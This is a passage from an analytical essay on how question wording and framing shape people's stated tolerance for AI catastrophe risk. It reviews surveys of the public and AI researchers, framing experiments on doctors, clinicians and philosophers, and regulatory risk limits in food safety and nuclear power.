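The word "expect" is also ambiguous. People may expect AI to meet the aviation standard the way they expect a restaurant to be clean. They would complain about a dirty restaurant, but they might still eat there. The 1978 survey of the League of Women Voters avoided this problem by telling participants that an acceptable level of safety was not the same as an ideal one.

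Finally, many people probably do not know that the risk of a fatal crash when flying is 1 in 30 million. Unless the survey gave this figure, respondents may have taken "as safe as commercial aviation" to mean only "very safe". A person who guessed that the risk was 1 in 10,000 would be asking for a standard 3,000 times looser than the one Noetel attributes to them.

On any of these readings, a respondent could give both answers without contradiction. The answers conflict only if the 94% meant that the probability of an AI catastrophe must stay close to the risk of a flight, whatever people gain in return. Noetel's headline depends on a reading close to this one.

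### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel does not show how the 4,000 was calculated. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the figure and gives a second one, 30,000, based on AI experts' forecasts, but does not show the calculation for either. But forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reproduce both numbers.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities for various threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, discussed the results in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of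 the world's population. The following calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly 10%, that extinction kills all 8 billion people, and that the risk is spread over 75 years.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected share of humanity killed | 2% × 10% + 0.38% = 0.58% | 12% × 10% + 3% = 4.2% |
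| Expected deaths per year | about 620,000 | about 4.5 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths per year | about 4,100 | about 30,000 |

Noetel's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day is also consistent with about 620,000 deaths a year. That is about 1,700 deaths a day, or 340 per plane, and the largest Dreamliner carries roughly that many people.

This reconstruction counts extinction twice, because any event that kills everyone also kills more than 10%. Correcting that lowers the multiples only slightly, to about 3,900 and 28,000. Comparing individual risk instead of total deaths makes a bigger difference. Aviation kills only 150 people a year partly because most people rarely fly. At a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight, 150 deaths correspond to 4.5 billion journeys, or about half a flight per person. By the superforecasters' estimates, the average person's annual risk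 of dying because of AI equals the risk of about 2,300 flights. For someone who flies ten times a year, that makes AI about 230 times as dangerous as flying, rather than 4,000 times.

A multiple of 230 is still very large, and no reasonable change to the arithmetic would bring AI close to the aviation standard. The forecasts are a weaker point in Noetel's argument than the arithmetic. About two-thirds of the expected deaths in the superforecasters' column come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, and the tournament's organisers found that the public's estimates of that risk could change enormously depending on how they asked the question.

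### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. The AI estimate fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the specialists that it could not have learned from random people on the internet.

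The institute then surveyed the same group again, this time showing them ten events with their probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants gave their estimates by filling in the *X* in "a 1-in-*X* chance". The median estimate of extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million.

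By coincidence, 1 in 30 million is also Noetel's figure for the risk of a flight. A 1 in 30 million chance that AI kills all 8 billion people comes to about 270 expected deaths, or fewer than four a year until 2100, which would make AI about 40 times less deadly than commercial aviation. The same people's original estimate of 2% would make AI about 14,000 times deadlier than aviation, counting only the risk of extinction.

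The institute changed both the response format and the examples, so the result does not show how much each contributed. People were also answering for the second time and may have thought about the question more. The experiments on "1 in *X*" described earlier found far smaller effects on perceived risk, which suggests that the examples mattered more here. But people in those experiments reacted to a probability the researcher had chosen, while here they had to come up with their own.

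A follow-up supports the idea that the examples influenced people's answers. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have treated the list as a ranking and meant that extinction was less likely than anything on it. Karger pointed out that these people could have a poor sense of small probabilities or could be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, changing the list changed their answers, as one would expect if they had a vague sense that extinction was unlikely but no definite probability in mind.

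Percentages are not necessarily a better guide to what people believe. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of extinction from AI and put it at about 15%. In everyday life, a 15% chance of something, such as rain, is low. Someone who has rarely thought about probabilities below 1% may choose 2% or 5% just to express that something is unlikely.

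Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez had some idea of how stings compare with lightning. Few people have a similar sense of whether AI is more likely to end humanity than a given newborn is to become president, and no records exist to check their answers.

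All these numbers are risk estimates, so they don't show that a new format would change people's tolerance for AI risk by a factor of 600,000, or at all. But they do raise a problem for comparing tolerance with estimates. Noetel's calculation bases the tolerance on a comparison with a very rare event, a fatal flight, while the estimates come from forecasters who were not given such comparisons. If people express "very unlikely" as 1% in one setting and 1 in 30 million in the other, a large gap can appear between their tolerance and their estimate even when they think the risk is acceptable.

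The forecasters in Noetel's calculation were superforecasters and specialists, who may be much less sensitive to the format than the public. In 2024 Karger said that the Forecasting Research Institute had not tested this, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. This result concerns near-term predictions and does not settle whether their probabilities of extinction would change with the format.

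### What polls let people say

Most polls on AI offer a short list of answers instead of asking about probabilities. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. "Slow" is easy to agree with because it does not specify how long a delay people would accept. Both someone who wants six months for extra testing and someone who would wait 50 years can choose it.

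Survey results also depend on how many answers people can choose from. In an Australian poll published by the philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026), the most popular approach to regulation was a balanced one that keeps people safe and enables innovation. When people had to choose between strict and minimal rules, 69% favoured strict ones. Neither result is wrong, but a campaigner could cite the first as evidence that Australians want moderation, or the second as evidence that they want strict rules.

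SARA 2025 also made people choose between two sides. In it, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 72% thought it should prioritise managing risks over driving innovation. These majorities are similar in size to Minderoo's 69%. Some respondents would probably have chosen a middle option if offered one, although they would still have leaned towards caution.

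The form of a question can matter a lot in polls about extinction, even when respondents don't have to give a probability. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to name up to three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. According to Rethink Priorities, a research group, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities observed that this method captures threats that people think of unprompted, and prevents them from choosing one they had never considered. In the 2024 round of SARA, by contrast, Australians judged AI the third most likely cause of extinction, after nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroids. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

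In October 2025 the pollster Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25% said yes. The other 75% probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about, not that there was none. Fewer people said yes here than called extinction moderately likely in SARA. The shorter period could explain this, but people could also say yes to Roy Morgan's question if they thought the probability was lower, such as 1 in 1,000.

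Some surveys do ask for a number, but don't let people give very small ones. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI in the next decade or two, using a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%. Like the side-effect study that accepted only whole percentages, it could not record any answer between 0% and 1%.

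| How people answered | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named up to three causes of extinction by 2100 | Americans; Dutch people | 7%; 11% mentioned AI |
| Yes or no: does AI present a risk of extinction within 20 years? | Australians, 2025 | 25% said yes |
| Rated the likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Australians, 2024 | About a third said at least "moderately likely" |
| Gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | College graduates | Median 2% |
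| Filled in "1 in *X*" after seeing ten examples | The same college graduates | Median 1 in 30 million |

Only the last two rows of the table come from the same respondents. The others differ in country, year and period as well as wording, so the table cannot show how much of the variation comes from the questions. Someone could easily choose a poll from it to support the claim that the public is alarmed about extinction from AI, or the claim that the public hardly thinks about it.

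### How bad extinction seems

A person's tolerance for a risk depends on how bad they think the outcome would be, and this judgment can also change with the question. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) studied this judgment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using three samples from the UK and the US with 2,507 people in total. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

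Most people chose the first difference. They wanted to prevent extinction, but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster humanity could recover from. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, when extinction involved less direct harm, or when the question was about an animal species instead of humans. Most people judged extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a future that would otherwise be extremely good.

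Schubert and his co-authors concluded that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering, and think less about the future that extinction would prevent. The prompts drew attention to that future, which many people considered important once they thought about it, and did not trick anyone. Some of the changes also gave people new information, since losing a wonderful future is worse than losing a mediocre one.

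Such a prompt could still change an acceptable-risk level substantially. In the first section's worked example, a loss of 990 from catastrophe gave a tolerance of 1% when the alternative was the status quo. If thinking about future generations raises that loss to 9,990, the tolerance falls to 0.1%. Schubert and his co-authors did not ask about tolerance, so nobody knows whether people would adjust it this way. But a survey designer's choice to mention future generations, rather than only deaths, may lead to stricter limits.

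### An hour at Harvard

People's estimates can also change when they hear an argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

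Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates how persuasive the event was. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so the smallest possible increase was 20 points. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer.

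The ranges may also have influenced the answers. Five of the seven were above 20%, and the lowest was "under 5%". A person without a number in mind might take the middle of the list as a normal answer. The same ranges would have hidden most of the change in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, since 2% and 1 in 30 million both count as "under 5%".

The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study also had no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they had just listened to an author of the book, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure could have affected the results even though the survey was anonymous.

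People who already knew more about the topic were less likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their probability estimate after the event and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The more and less familiar groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers' increases did not just bring them level with the others.

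This pattern fits the idea that people form an answer on the spot when a question is new to them and have a more settled one when they have thought about it before. But it also fits the possibility that the newcomers were learning. Hearing an argument for the first time can be a good reason to change an estimate, whereas switching from percentages to "1 in *X*" is not. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which could mean that they understood the issue better or that they had heard mostly one side of it. The researchers did not ask how much risk people would accept, so the event may have changed the audience's view of the danger without changing how much risk they would tolerate.

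### The experiment nobody has published

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to different wordings of a question about acceptable AI risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a fairly similar method, giving AI researchers and members of the public one of two question formats, but it asked about AI systems that have experiences of their own. The evidence that wording changes tolerance for AI catastrophe is therefore indirect, coming from experiments on other risks and from the large effect of format on estimates of extinction risk.

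An experiment on AI would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the benefits from SARA 2025 to all participants and ask for the highest risk of catastrophe by 2100 they would accept. Half the participants would answer with a percentage and half with "1 in *X*", and half of each group would first see examples of rare events. These four groups would let researchers separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples, which was not possible in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

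Researchers should also ask each person to estimate the risk in the same format as the level they would tolerate. Suppose people using percentages typically estimate the risk at 2% and would tolerate 0.2%, while those using "1 in *X*" estimate it at 1 in 30 million and would tolerate 1 in 300 million. The two groups would give very different numbers, but both would think that AI was ten times too dangerous. If only the estimates changed with the format and the tolerance stayed at 0.2%, the group using percentages would want AI development to stop and the other would see no reason to worry.

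## Experiments and surveys on experts

The *parity argument* is that if unstable answers disqualify laypeople from saying how much risk is acceptable, they disqualify experts too. This argument works only if experts' answers are also unstable. The wording of a question might affect doctors and AI researchers less than most survey respondents, because they work with probabilities far more often. Psychologists have tested the stability of experts' answers most thoroughly in medicine.

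### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), working with Amos Tversky, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, participants chose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of them read these figures:

| Out of 100 people treated | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
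| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 in 100 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% chose radiation when given the survival figures and 44% when given the death figures. They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

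The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. *Puzzle*, a teaching page from Statistics.com, reports that 84% of the doctors chose surgery with the survival wording and 50% with the mortality wording. That gap of 34 percentage points is larger than the 26 points for all three groups combined.

The physicians presumably knew more about lung cancer than these figures showed. Participants in all three groups also found surgery more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, so they apparently already had opinions about surgery and radiation, but the wording still influenced the physicians.

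Physicians don't normally choose treatments by imagining that they are ill, but wording also affects the advice they give. In another experiment, physicians considered whether to recommend removing a patient's healthy breast to prevent cancer. When the question described an increase in the death rate, 64% recommended the operation, and 46% did when it described an equal decrease in the survival rate.

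### Doctors and patients given the same trial

Researchers in Geneva later compared doctors with patients in a postal survey, which 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients answered. The survey described an imaginary trial in which a new drug reduced deaths from 6% to 4% but caused more side effects. Each person read one of four versions, chosen at random, and judged whether the new drug was more effective than the old one.

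| How the letter described the result | Doctors who called the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survived, instead of 94% | 52% | 52% |
| 4% died, instead of 6% | 68% | 67% |
| Deaths fell by a third | 94% | 89% |
| All three descriptions | 70% | 71% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant.

The high figures for "deaths fell by a third" are partly reasonable, because that description leaves out how many people die. It would also fit a fall from 60% to 40%, which would take a far more effective drug. Survival and death rates contain the same information, yet switching between them changed the doctors' answers by 16 points and the patients' by 15. The review *What do we know about communicating risk?* reports that relative figures such as "a third fewer deaths" also influence professionals' decisions much more than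 absolute ones.

People who saw all three descriptions answered much like those who saw only the death rates. In an earlier study using the lung-cancer figures, patients who saw both survival and death rates also chose as people shown only death rates would be expected to. Showing people both versions therefore doesn't necessarily produce an answer halfway between the two.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters less in real treatment decisions. Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on additional treatment for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when physicians stressed the bad outcomes, but found no significant link between framing and the treatment chosen. However, the physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation in framing to study, and a sample of 100 could easily be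 too small to detect a moderate effect. Patients may also have relied on their doctor's recommendation instead of working out a preference from the figures.

Training reduces framing effects a little. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* found that several framing effects shrank after medical students and residents in Argentina learned about probability and sampling. The most persistent effects came from describing a single feature positively or negatively, such as giving a survival rate or a death rate, and from the size of the numbers used. Both can affect answers to questions about acceptable AI risk.

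### Twenty patients in a hundred

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists make a decision much closer to setting an acceptable-risk level. Before a hospital discharges a patient with a history of violence, they must judge whether the chance that the patient will hurt someone is low enough.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, described the same risk to clinicians in two formats. When clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act after discharge, 41% refused to release the patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. A follow-up, *Communicating Violence Risk*, repeats the suggested explanation that people visualise frequencies more easily than probabilities. Clinicians who read the frequency version may have pictured 20 violent people.

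The researchers told the clinicians what the risk was, so the difference reflects how much risk they would accept rather than how they estimated it. This makes the result better evidence about expert tolerance than most of the medical experiments. However, a 20% chance of violence is very different from a small chance of extinction, and each clinician was deciding about one imaginary patient.

The clinicians' estimates also depended on the response format. In other experiments, Slovic and colleagues had them read summaries of real cases and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale let them distinguish more finely between small probabilities. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities did not remove this effect, and neither did teaching the clinicians how to make such judgments.

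Clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities. But they saw a patient as more dangerous when the same estimate was written as "10 out of 100" than when it was written as "10%". If the same happened with AI, the effects of the format might not cancel out even if people gave their estimate and their tolerance in the same format.

### Professional philosophers

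Philosophers have a better claim to expertise on values than doctors, who are experts on illness, because philosophers study moral questions professionally and have practice in noticing when two descriptions are equivalent.

In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and a set of trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. The philosophers' answers depended on the wording of the disease problem and the order of the trolley problems. These effects were no smaller for philosophers than for academics from other fields.

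Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about different versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this made no difference. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects did no better, and neither did those who called themselves experts on the issues or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. A survey about AI risk therefore could not identify people with settled views just by asking them whether they had any.

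### When will machines do everything?

Several large surveys of AI researchers have tested different wordings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

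Some researchers gave the years by which the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the event happens within *t* years, the first group estimated *t* for fixed values of *F*, and the second estimated *F* for fixed values of *t*. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of the event by 2050 should be able to report that belief in either format.

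Grace and colleagues call the two formats logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, but found that wording affected the answers to all their prediction questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect persisted in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years when they named years, and after 34 when they named probabilities. Each researcher supplied only three points, and the survey team used a standard formula to fill in the rest of the curve. That procedure might account for part of the gap.

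Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the forecast even more. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 45 years, and the same chance that they could do every job within 122 years. In 2023, the forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for jobs. This looks inconsistent because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

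The two questions differed in other ways, however. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about jobs first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking in detail about what a surgeon does could give them good reason to expect full automation later. Even so, a difference of about 70 years is large for people who work on the technology, and Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that the forecasts are not very accurate.

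### Three questions about extinction

The 2023 survey also included three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each researcher saw only one.

| What the researchers gave a probability for | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
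| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher argues that these answers are similar enough to show that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk however the question is asked. A move from 5% to 10% is small compared with the public's 600,000-fold change.

The question about losing control of AI had a mean 3.2 points higher than the broader question about AI advances, when it should have been lower. If humans lose control of AI and this causes their extinction, then AI advances have caused it too, and the broader question also covers other disasters, such as a dictator using AI to take permanent power. With groups of this size, the difference is too large to put down easily to chance. The question about losing control also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%.

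Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have read the question as "If humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher answer. In that case their answers were consistent, but anyone quoting the result would misunderstand what they meant.

Researchers also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction listed as an example. This is well below the 14% to 19% in the table, although one might expect assuming that the machines exist to raise the figure. It may have been lower because researchers had to leave room for good outcomes, or because some counted permanent disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad.

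The largest uncertainty is whether a researcher who answers "5%" means 5%. The FAQ points out that someone who thought the risk was one in a million and felt they had to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. But answers from college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey showed that people can choose 5% without being committed to any figure near it.

AI researchers may be more careful with numbers than those graduates. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. If reflection reminded people how rare most disasters are, one would expect lower probabilities from this group. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a list of rare events might still lower researchers' estimates to some degree.

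### What AI researchers would accept

All these figures are risk estimates. No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, so nobody knows whether their tolerance would change with the wording of the question.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Answers ranged from "never" to developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. AI safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about one in ten people who received the survey responded, and about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, so the comparison includes very few of them.

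The 2023 survey instead asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% wanted slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The survey asked researchers to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry that slowing down would let a careless rival get ahead.

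Even combined with the median estimate of 5%, this result does not show that most AI researchers would tolerate a 5% risk of extinction. Some of those who wanted faster progress may have thought the risk was close to zero, while others may have thought it was high but that a slower pace would not reduce it. Neither group has said what probability would be too high.

Experts can also agree that risk should be acceptable without specifying a level. In another survey, which had 475 respondents from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% gave priority to AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over the direct pursuit of AGI. Respondents could choose that answer whether they would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe or only one in a billion.

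### How far researchers and the public agree

That result appears in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which also reports the team's own survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024. The team partly copied the questions from surveys of the UK public, and had expected the researchers and the public to disagree widely.

Researchers and the public picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Among researchers, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

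O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons too precisely. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample came from one and was surveyed a year earlier. The researchers who took part may also have been unusual, since the final sample contains only 4% of the about 100,000 who were invited.

If the pattern is right, the two groups could have different tolerances even if they saw a catastrophe as equally bad. In the first section's worked example, a benefit of 10 and a loss of 990 gave a tolerance of 1% when the alternative was the status quo. A researcher who puts the benefit at 30 and agrees about the loss would accept a risk of up to

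30 / (30 + 990) ≈ 2.9%.

This disagreement would be about how much good AI can do, and neither side need be confused or inconsistent. A limit set by researchers could then be nearly three times as high as one set by the public, even if everyone's answers were stable.

The researchers may also differ in what they expect to happen if they refuse AGI. About half of them thought AGI was inevitable, and they were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A person who believes AGI will arrive anyway has less to gain by refusing it.

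The survey does not show that researchers and the public agree about catastrophe. When researchers had to name their greatest worry about AI, about 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that such risks get too much attention. But in the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. A researcher could give both answers if, for example, they thought extinction had a 5% chance but criminal misuse of AI was more pressing.

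O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction at all, because doing so assumes that researchers have special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of well-informed people are better than unacknowledged ones. This is a reasonable defence of asking researchers for estimates, but it gives them no special standing on how much risk is acceptable.

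### Can practice make tolerances stable?

Professional knowledge does little to protect people from framing, but practice at making a particular kind of decision sometimes does. The economist John List tested the effect of practice at a sports-card show by giving people one of two collectibles of similar value and offering to swap it for the other. He handed out the items at random, so about half should have preferred the one they did not get. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, apparently because they counted giving up their item as a loss.

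List later gave randomly chosen people practice at trading, to rule out the possibility that dealers trade readily only because people who dislike parting with things don't become dealers. The practice made these people more willing to swap too. Experienced dealers also readily traded mugs and chocolate bars, so the habit carried over to goods they did not deal in.

Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely (1999) found that when people are new to a type of choice, their preferences become more stable as they make choices, particularly difficult ones. On this evidence, someone who has repeatedly had to choose between safety and other benefits might have a steadier risk tolerance than someone who has only read about the subject.

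People with experience in one kind of decision can be swayed as easily as anyone else by how another kind is presented. In 2005 Michael Haigh and John List had professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and a group of students bet on a series of identical gambles. Both groups bet less when they saw the result of every round than when they saw the results of several rounds together, even though the odds were the same. The traders' bets changed more than the students'. The traders may have been used to reacting quickly to each loss, which can be useful on a trading floor.

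Tversky and Kahneman explain why experience often fails to make decisions consistent. To learn from an outcome, a person needs to see it soon, know which decision caused it, have some idea what would have happened otherwise, and face similar decisions again. The card dealers met all four conditions, because they could see what their cards would fetch elsewhere and make another trade a few minutes later.

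Doctors often have less evidence to learn from. A surgeon may operate on hundreds of people with lung cancer but never finds out how long those patients would have lived if treated with radiation instead. This may be one reason physicians in the 1982 experiment were as sensitive to wording as patients were.

None of these conditions holds for a global catastrophe. Engineers can improve their estimates of risk by learning from near misses and small accidents, and AI researchers can improve theirs by checking their forecasts about when a robot will fold laundry. But a person who says that a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable gets no comparable evidence that the limit should have been 0.1%. At either level of risk, a catastrophe is unlikely but possible, so neither outcome would show that the limit was wrong.

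## Risk limits set by regulators, economists and AI developers

The doctors, philosophers and AI researchers in these studies usually had a few minutes to answer. Regulators can spend years setting an acceptable-risk level, with staff to gather data and critics to challenge the result. If careful thought makes people's tolerance for risk more stable, agencies that face similar dangers should set similar limits, and they should be able to explain why a limit is not ten times higher or lower.

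### One in a million

The best-known limit is a one-in-a-million chance of developing cancer over a lifetime, which US agencies have applied to food, drinking water and polluted land. In 1991 the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly traced it to a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute, who wanted to estimate safe doses of carcinogens from animal experiments. No experiment can prove that a dose carries no risk, so they needed to choose a level of risk low enough to count as "virtual safety". They suggested 1 in 100 million and noted that other arbitrary definitions could be used instead.

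Mantel and Bryan's number entered government policy because of drugs for farm animals. Since 1962, US law had let farmers give animals a carcinogenic drug as long as tests found no residue in the meat. Chemists kept learning to detect smaller traces, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive a test needed to be. In 1973 it proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure of 1 in 100 million. It changed the figure to 1 in a million in the final rule in 1977 because it had concluded that the stricter one would restrict drugs without protecting people much better.

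The United States then had about 220 million people. If all of them had faced the risk, a limit of one in 100 million would have meant about two extra cancers over a lifetime, and a limit of one in a million about 220, or three a year. Hundreds of thousands of Americans died of cancer every year, so the agency could raise its limit a hundredfold with little practical effect. It also had no strong reason to choose one in a million over one in 300,000 or one in 5 million.

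According to Kelly, the FDA used one in a million to mean a risk so small it was essentially zero. Others later treated it as the most risk anyone should have to bear, which is a far stricter use of the number.

### Limits for nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It started from the dangers that Americans already faced. About 5 in 10,000 died in accidents of all kinds each year, and the commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to that risk for an average person living nearby:

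5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 2 million a year.

It used the same fraction, one-thousandth, for cancer. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so a nuclear plant should add no more than about 2 cancer deaths per million people a year.

A limit defined relative to another risk changes when that risk changes. The rate of accidental deaths in the US rose by more than half between 1986 and 2023, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the goal would therefore allow reactors to become more dangerous because more people die of overdoses. The commission also adopted a second goal, that nuclear power should be no riskier to society than competing ways of generating electricity, but didn't derive a numerical limit from it. Air pollution from coal plants has killed many thousands of Americans, so a limit based on that comparison would probably have been much looser.

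Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its limits in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. For workers, it set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year, which was about the most that British workers ordinarily accepted, apart from a few groups such as deep-sea fishing crews. Like Starr, the regulator was inferring acceptance from the risks people already ran. For the public, it divided the figure by ten to get 1 in 10,000 a year, which it noted was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It considered a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company had to keep reducing the risk until further safety would cost far more than it was worth.

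The British figure of "one in a million" is a risk per year, while the American one is a lifetime limit for cancer. Over 70 years, the British figure comes to about 70 in a million, or 70 times the American limit.

The two nuclear regulators' figures also seem far apart. For someone who lives near a plant, the British maximum of 1 in 10,000 is 200 times the American goal of 1 in 2 million. Much of this gap arises because the British figure marks the point where a plant has to close or improve whatever the cost, whereas the American one is an aim. For new nuclear stations, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times the American goal.

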